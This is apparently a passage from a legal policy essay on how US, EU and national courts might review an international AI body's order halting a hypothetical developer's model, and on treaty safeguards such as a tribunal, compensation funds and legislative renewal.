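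On day 2 Halden sues the Commerce Department and the secretary in a federal court in Washington. It cannot sue the council, which has immunity. It asks for a temporary restraining order. A judge can grant one within hours, and it normally lasts no more than 14 days, with one extension. Under the test that the Supreme Court set out in *Winter* (2008), Halden would have to show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that an injunction is in the public interest. In *Winter* the court let the Navy keep training with sonar that might injure whales, because it thought the Navy's need for training outweighed any harm.

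By day 4 the judge has probably heard both sides. Lost income usually does not count as irreparable harm, though some judges accept it when the claimant could never recover the money from the government. Halden has a fair chance of getting permission to serve at least some customers through a filter that blocks the dangerous requests, but very little chance of getting permission to publish the weights, because publication would settle the matter before the trial.

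Between day 7 and day 28, the judge decides whether to issue a preliminary injunction, which would last until the end of the case. The government can show classified evidence to the judge alone. In *Ralls* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged an order to give up wind farms near a Navy base. The D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but not the classified evidence. Halden would therefore receive the test results and could try to reproduce them, but it might learn nothing about the intelligence report except that it existed. If the agency that supplied the report had forbidden the council to pass it on, the American judge would not see it either, and the government would have to rely on the tests.

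The standard of review depends on whether the Administrative Procedure Act applies. If it does, Halden benefits from *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear one. The judge would then decide whether "unacceptable risk" covers a model that merely might be misused. If the statute plainly leaves that judgement to the department, the judge would only check that the department had stayed within the limits Congress set. Judges would still defer a good deal on the technical facts.

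Anthropic's other dispute with the government shows how much a ruling can depend on a statute's wording. In March 2026 the Defense Department excluded the company's products as a "supply chain risk", after Anthropic had refused to let it use the company's models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that courts ruled differently under two similar statutes. On 27 August a judge in California set aside a designation under the statute that required sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", because the company had openly enforced its contract terms in good faith. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the other statute, which covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product.

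The appeals judges read "manipulate" as requiring no bad motive and readily accepted the department's view of the facts. They found "ample support" for its security concerns, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. They also held that the company had received due process because the department had promptly explained the exclusion and let the company contest it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries.

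These rulings came almost six and almost seven months after the department's decision. Halden would probably wait about as long for a final judgment and might have replaced the model by then. If Halden won, the judge would most likely set the order aside or send it back to the department for better reasons. The United States would still be bound by the treaty, so Congress or the department would need another way to comply.

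If Congress had copied the export-control exemption into the new law, Halden would do much worse. *Loper Bright* rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, so the department could argue that the ruling did not apply, and Halden would have to show that the department had acted entirely outside its powers.

The case might also end without a ruling. In *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al (2023)*, a company challenged export controls on files for 3D-printed guns. After a hearing on the company's request for an injunction, the government told the judge that the dispute was moot because the State Department no longer regulated those exports. Legion's case ended in a similar way. American courts can still decide a dispute that ends too soon for them to rule on it and is likely to happen again, and Halden's lawyers would ask them to.

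### The same order in the EU

Suppose that Halden is a French company and that the EU has joined the treaty. On day 1 the European Commission could act under an existing law, the EU's AI Act, which puts it in charge of supervising general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. That power would probably cover both the service and the publication of the weights. It is much less clear that it would cover a model that Halden was still training and had not yet put on the market.

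The Commission normally has to give a company at least ten working days to respond before it decides. In an urgent case it can skip that step. The weights are due out on day 10, so it would probably act at once and hear Halden afterwards.

On day 2 Halden asks the General Court in Luxembourg to annul the decision. Suing does not suspend the decision, so Halden must request a suspension separately. The court's president can grant one for a short period before the Commission has replied. After that, Halden must show that it has an arguable case, that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment, and that its interests outweigh the public's. Financial loss seldom counts as such harm unless it threatens the company's survival.

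This court is often slower than an American one at this stage. In November 2023 ByteDance, which owns TikTok, challenged the EU's decision to put it under special rules for the largest digital platforms. About three months later the court's president refused to suspend the decision, and the court dismissed the whole case in July 2024 under a faster procedure than usual. A start-up that earned nearly all its income from the halted model would have a stronger case for urgency than ByteDance did, but the president would be as unlikely as an American judge to let it release the weights.

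The Commission would have more difficulty with the intelligence report. Under the *Kadi* rule, it could not keep the report from the judges, though the General Court's rules allow them, in exceptional cases, to rely on security material that the other side has not seen. If the foreign agency refused to release its report to the court, the judges would disregard it. The decision could still survive on the test results alone, since one well-founded reason is enough. The Commission would be wise to repeat the tests itself on day 1, if it has staff who can do that.

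European judges would decide for themselves what the AI Act means, much as American judges now do with a statute. On complex technical questions they look for obvious errors, but they also check that the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete enough to support the conclusion. They would also ask whether a milder measure would have worked. Halden could argue from the June episode, which ended after Anthropic built a better filter, that the Commission should have demanded one before shutting down the service. Halden could not make a comparable argument about the weights, because anyone who runs a published model on their own machines can remove the filter.

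If Halden won, the court would annul the Commission's decision. It could keep the decision in force for a few months while the Commission corrected its mistake, as the Court of Justice did in Kadi's first case. The Commission would most likely then issue a second decision with better evidence and perhaps narrower terms.

The timetable would change if EU law left enforcement to a French regulator. Halden would then sue the regulator in a French administrative court, where an urgent-applications judge has 48 hours to rule on an alleged serious and obviously unlawful breach of a fundamental freedom. That is faster than any procedure at the EU courts in Luxembourg. But if the regulator was only carrying out an EU measure, the French judge could not declare that measure invalid. The judge could suspend the French order only on strict conditions, one of which is to refer the question of the measure's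 validity to the European Court of Justice.

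## Can national checks be built in without letting one country undo the agreement?

If a judge let Halden, the invented developer, publish its model, the council's order would still bind the other members, but they would have less reason to obey it. They would be restraining their own developers while the dangerous model circulated anyway. Every refusal has this effect, however well reasoned. The burden is also uneven, because only countries with independent courts must accept rulings their governments did not want. A government that controls its judges can choose to enforce an order or quietly ignore it.

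### What one refusal costs the others

Suppose Norland and two partners each host one AI developer, and an AI body orders all three countries to stop a dangerous kind of model. Enforcing the order costs a country 3 points in lost business. Each country that enforces it makes all three safer, which is worth 2 points to each. The numbers are invented, and the table shows Norland's result.

| | Norland enforces | Norland refuses |
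|---|---|---|
| Both partners enforce | 3 | 4 |
| One partner enforces | 1 | 2 |
| Neither partner enforces | −1 | 0 |

Norland is one point better off refusing, whatever its partners do. Its partners face the same choice, and if all three refuse, each gets 0 instead of the 3 it would get if none refused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If Norland's judges annul the order, the result is the same as if its government had cheated. Norland rises from 3 points to 4, and each partner falls from 3 to 1. The partners may not be able to tell which has happened, since a government that wants to escape an order can defend it badly in court and then blame the judges.

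All this assumes that the order is sound. If the model is harmless, Norland loses 3 points by enforcing the order and nobody is safer, so a court that blocks it saves Norland 3 points and takes nothing from the partners. Blocking a sound order leaves the three countries 3 points worse off in total. On these numbers, the group gains from the court as long as the court blocks more mistaken orders than sound ones. But Norland gains from blocking either kind, so judges who consider only Norland have little reason to tell them apart carefully.

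### Can courts act together?

In 1993, the international lawyer Eyal Benvenisti compared national judges to the prisoners in this dilemma, because they would not restrain their own governments without some assurance that foreign judges would do the same. He was more hopeful in *Reclaiming Democracy* (Benvenisti, 2008), since courts face the same questions repeatedly and can make their cooperation depend on what other courts do. Suppose Norland's partners would stop enforcing for good after its first refusal. If Norland refused, it would get 4 points once and nothing afterwards, instead of 3 points every time. Norland would gain from refusing only if it valued each future round at less than a quarter of the one before.

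Benvenisti argues that judges signal their willingness to cooperate by citing one another and relying on shared texts, such as treaties. A court that acts alone risks looking like a troublemaker, and other countries can bypass its government. If several courts take the same position, it is harder to isolate any of them. *National Courts, Domestic Democracy, and the Evolution of International Law* (Benvenisti and Downs, 2009) adds that acting together helps courts resist foreign pressure on their governments. A strict court can also help its government negotiate, because the government can say that its judges would reject a worse deal. This works only if the other side needs that country's agreement.

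His best evidence comes from asylum cases. A court that reads the 1951 Refugee Convention generously may attract people whom other countries turn away, so judges have a reason to follow each other's rulings. In 1993 the Canadian Supreme Court drew on a 1985 American decision about who counts as a refugee. Judges in Australia, New Zealand and Britain then cited the Canadian ruling, and in 2000 an American appeals court gave up its own reading and adopted the common one. Asylum judges had also founded an international association, which had 332 members from 52 countries by August 2007.

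Unlike courts in most other countries, those in France and Germany refused refugee status to people fleeing militias and other groups outside the state's control. Britain's highest court therefore stopped the government from sending a Somali asylum seeker to Germany and an Algerian to France. Germany's highest administrative court knew that foreign courts disagreed with it, but thought the German legislature's intention was clear. The judges had not resolved the disagreement by 2004, when EU governments settled it with a directive that adopted the majority's reading.

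Benvenisti also cites rulings against anti-terrorism measures in Britain and Canada. Those rulings limited national laws, and none refused to carry out a binding international decision. In 2007, the Swiss and Turkish courts deferred to the Security Council on sanctions. He accepts that judges will not cooperate where it would damage their national economies, and trade law supports this. European judges have declined to enforce WTO rules partly because their trading partners' courts do not enforce them.

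The record suggests that coordination among national courts protects the courts better than it protects agreements. If judges in several countries jointly refused a halt order, they would undo it faster than one court could. An AI treaty would also need judges to agree on when to uphold an order. They might have a reason to agree, since a country whose judges readily suspended halt orders could attract developers trying to avoid such orders.

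Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, where this kind of cooperation is least likely. Benvenisti attributes the US Supreme Court's reluctance to take part to the country's power, because a powerful country's politics need little protection from outside pressure. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party. Courts can also lose their independence. The legal scholar Hostovsky Brandes warns that when populists govern, criticism of judges may lead to laws that limit the courts' authority.

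### Judges who count people abroad

In the three-country game, judges are careless about sound orders because the losses fall on foreigners. Benvenisti (2025), in *When Solange I Met Neubauer*, proposes that judges take those losses into account. He combines two decisions of the German Constitutional Court: *Solange I*, the 1974 ruling that it could test European measures against the German constitution, and *Neubauer*, its 2021 climate decision. People in Bangladesh and Nepal were among those who complained that Germany was doing too little about climate change. The court let them bring the case because the constitution's rights do not stop at the border. It added that Germany might owe them less protection than people living in Germany, and found no violation of its duties towards them.

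Benvenisti argues that if a country's constitution protects people abroad, a court reviewing an international decision must ask how its ruling would affect them. He imagines a German court finding that international pollution standards for ships are too lax. Stricter rules in German ports could raise transport costs for poor producers in distant countries, so the court might order the authorities to delay the rules for those countries' products.

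When a Norland court blocks a sound order, Norland gains 1 point and the partners lose 4 between them. Judges would therefore uphold the order if they gave foreign losses even a small weight, anything more than a quarter of the weight they give domestic ones. They would still block a mistaken order, because blocking it does not hurt the partners.

The judges would still need to know whether the order was sound and want to use their power fairly. Benvenisti takes seriously Doreen Lustig and Joseph Weiler's warning that courts can use the German doctrine to put national values above those of the international community. As an example, he cites a 2010 Polish ruling on the EU's Lisbon Treaty that celebrated national sovereignty. The duty to foreigners he proposes is meant to counter this, but a court that wanted to defend national identity would probably not adopt it. He leaves open whether judges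 should respect the rights of people in countries whose own courts do not reciprocate. That question matters in practice for an AI treaty because American constitutional law gives foreigners abroad little protection.

### A tribunal that national courts can trust

Treaty drafters can change what a national court has to decide, even though they cannot make its judges care about foreigners. They could create an independent tribunal to hear complaints against the international body. This would protect developers, who could ask the tribunal to annul a council decision. It would also protect the agreement, because the tribunal's rulings would apply in every member country at once. National judges could then decline to review the council's decisions themselves, as they do under the equivalent protection test.

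International organisations rarely create such tribunals without pressure. Benvenisti notes that the World Bank set up its staff tribunal only after it became clear that national courts might hear complaints about its employment policies. The Court of Arbitration for Sport in Switzerland changed its procedures after the German speed skater Claudia Pechstein challenged its independence in Munich, though later litigants still found faults in the court.

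The Seabed Disputes Chamber, which hears disputes about deep-sea mining, is a useful model. Companies with mining contracts can bring claims there against the International Seabed Authority, and member countries must enforce the chamber's decisions as they would those of their own highest courts. The judges may not replace the Authority's discretion with their own. In a similar AI tribunal, a developer could argue that the council had broken the treaty, but not simply that it had chosen a bad policy.

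A tribunal fails if one member can stop it from sitting, as the United States did with the WTO's Appellate Body. The International Court of Justice prevents this by keeping judges in office until they are replaced and giving no country a veto over their election. A tribunal can also lose national judges' trust if its own judges serve short terms and depend on the council for reappointment.

National courts could refer questions to such a tribunal, as judges in the EU already do with the Court of Justice when they doubt an EU measure. The Court gives everyone the same answer, which stops one national court from undoing a common rule. But the answer usually takes more than a year, though an urgent procedure can cut this to a few months. A national court can also reject the answer, as German judges did over the European Central Bank's bond purchases.

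An American court would have constitutional difficulty accepting a binding answer from a foreign tribunal, but an advisory answer would be easier to accept. Since 2018 the highest courts of some European countries have been able to ask the European Court of Human Rights for a non-binding opinion. Congress has gone further in one area, anti-dumping duties. Since 1989 panels of American and Canadian experts have been able to replace national courts in reviewing the duties each country imposes on the other's goods. The panels apply the law of the country that imposed the duty, so they are easier to accept but cannot produce a common rule.

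### Remedies that leave the order in force

Judges can also send a faulty decision back without suspending it. American courts sometimes do this with agency rules, after weighing how serious the fault is against how much disruption annulment would cause. This protects the agreement because no member stops enforcing the decision. Benvenisti and Downs (2012) argue that review by national courts can give legislatures and civil society a chance to weigh in on international regulation. Sending a decision back with the judges' criticisms would give them that chance.

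When a court returns a decision to officials but leaves it in force, the delay harms the person affected, and the officials have little reason to hurry. In 2002 the D.C. Circuit returned a rule on payments between phone companies to the Federal Communications Commission and left it in force. Six years later the commission had still not justified the rule, and the court said it would strike the rule down unless the commission did so within four months. An AI treaty could avoid this by making a returned order lapse unless the council gave adequate reasons within, say, 30 days. The treaty would also have to require the council to reply to national courts, since a national judge can normally return a decision only to a national authority.

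Replacing the body's immunity with a claims procedure would let people seek compensation from it without letting any court stop its work. Victims of a tanker spill can already sue the international oil pollution funds in the courts of the country where the damage occurred, and other member countries must enforce the judgments. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea pay into these funds. Developers could pay into a similar fund to compensate businesses harmed by a mistaken halt order, or customers whose secrets were leaked by inspectors.

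The main weakness is the limit on what such a fund can pay. After the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, losses were so far above the limit that victims at first received only 15 per cent of their assessed losses. A mistaken order against a leading AI developer could cost more than most governments would agree to insure. Drafters would also have to decide whether people could claim for harm caused by the council's failure to act. If they could not, the council would have a financial reason to do too little.

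### Letting judges see the evidence

A tribunal or national court cannot judge whether an order is sound without seeing the evidence. Some countries let judges examine secret material and appoint a lawyer with security clearance to challenge it for the person affected. In 2007 the Canadian Supreme Court struck down a procedure for deporting suspected terrorists on confidential evidence and pointed to British practice as an alternative. Canada's Parliament introduced such lawyers the next year, and the court upheld the new system in 2014.

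Letting a lawyer see secret material on a client's behalf protects the quality of the decision more than it protects the client. After seeing it, the lawyer normally needs a judge's permission to discuss the case with the client, and so may not learn of an innocent explanation. That matters less to an AI developer when the secret is a test result that its engineers could have explained to the lawyer in advance.

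The system also depends on foreign governments trusting the court. In 2010 British judges published a summary of American intelligence about the treatment of a detainee, Binyam Mohamed, although the government warned that this could damage intelligence sharing. In 2013 Parliament restricted the courts' power to order such disclosures. An AI treaty could require any member that supplied evidence for a halt order to show it to a small group of judges with security clearance. Governments would then probably supply less evidence, but the council could not shut down a company based on evidence that no judge had seen.

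### A role for legislatures

Public consultation on delegates' instructions lets people object before a decision binds anyone. The American agencies consulted the public this way during the Basel II talks. Consultation poses little risk to the agreement, because the delegate still has to persuade the other members. However, well-funded companies usually send the most comments, and a public negotiating position shows other governments what the delegate might concede.

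Germany gives its parliament more than a consultative role in the European Stability Mechanism, the fund that lends to euro countries in a financial crisis. Under a 2012 law, Germany's representative must vote against important decisions that the Bundestag has not approved. If every country had such a rule, any parliament could block a rescue, so the fund's treaty has an emergency procedure in which 85 per cent of the votes is enough to approve a loan. Votes depend on how much capital each country has contributed, so only Germany, France and Italy can block an emergency loan alone.

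Parliament's approval also takes time and makes secrecy difficult. In 2011 Germany tried to give urgent and confidential decisions about an earlier rescue fund to a panel of nine members of the Bundestag. The Constitutional Court rejected most of this arrangement the following year because it excluded the other members. It accepted the panel only for secret bond purchases. Halt orders might qualify for a similar exception.

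A treaty could also make the body's powers expire unless legislatures renew them. This would help with AI, because legislators approving a treaty today cannot know what its council will be regulating in five years. But if renewal needs unanimity, any member can end the powers by doing nothing. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN team investigating chemical attacks in Syria, after the team had blamed the Syrian government for several. In 2018 the members of the chemical weapons treaty got round the veto by voting 82 to 24 to let their own organisation identify attackers.

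Drafters can avoid this by making the powers continue unless enough legislatures object. Under a similar EU procedure, the European Commission must reconsider a proposed law if a third of national parliaments complain within eight weeks that the matter should be left to the member states. Parliaments reached that threshold in 2012, 2013 and 2016, and the Commission withdrew only the first proposal. A stronger version for an AI body could end a power if a third of the legislatures voted against it. No country could do this alone, but a group of countries with no leading AI developers could, so the votes might need weighting.

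### Standards, inspections and halt orders

AI standards need only light checks, because regulators can already soften or delay the standards without breaking a treaty. Public consultation suits them best, since negotiators have time to read the comments and little of the subject matter is secret. Renewal votes would be useful if members had promised to adopt future standards. A tribunal would add little, and might discourage regulators from agreeing to ambitious standards.

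Inspections mostly need a national judge who can issue a warrant quickly and has clearance to see why the inspectors chose a site. Referral would be too slow for a surprise visit, because the owner could move or delete the evidence while the judge waited for an answer. A claims procedure would deal with leaked secrets. No single member should be able to end the inspectors' mandate by vetoing its renewal, since the country most eager to end it may be the one they are investigating.

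Halt orders call for the strongest safeguards because they can destroy a company. The body would need a tribunal with judges on call who could rule within days and see the secret evidence. A fund could compensate developers for mistakes. National courts could send an order back with a deadline. They could also refer questions to the tribunal if it answered them as quickly as it heard urgent complaints. National judges could keep their usual power to suspend an order when it concerns an online service that the developer can switch off again. The implementing law could bar them from allowing a model's weights to be published before the tribunal had ruled, though some constitutions might not permit that limit.

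The treaty should also set out what happens if a national court still blocks a sound order. Other members could remain bound for a fixed period while the country found a lawful way to comply and compensated them. If Norland had to pay each partner 1 point, it would end with 2 points, less than the 3 it gets from enforcing, and each partner would have 2 instead of 1. Norland's judges could then protect the developer's rights without giving the country an advantage. The tribunal would have to decide whether the order had been sound, because Norland should not pay for blocking a mistaken one.

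Compensation has worked poorly in trade, where the United States could afford to pay Brazil for several years and keep its cotton subsidies. A country with a leading AI developer might also decide that blocking an order is worth the payment, or block it and not pay. If the order concerned a model whose weights were already public, the money would not make other countries safer.
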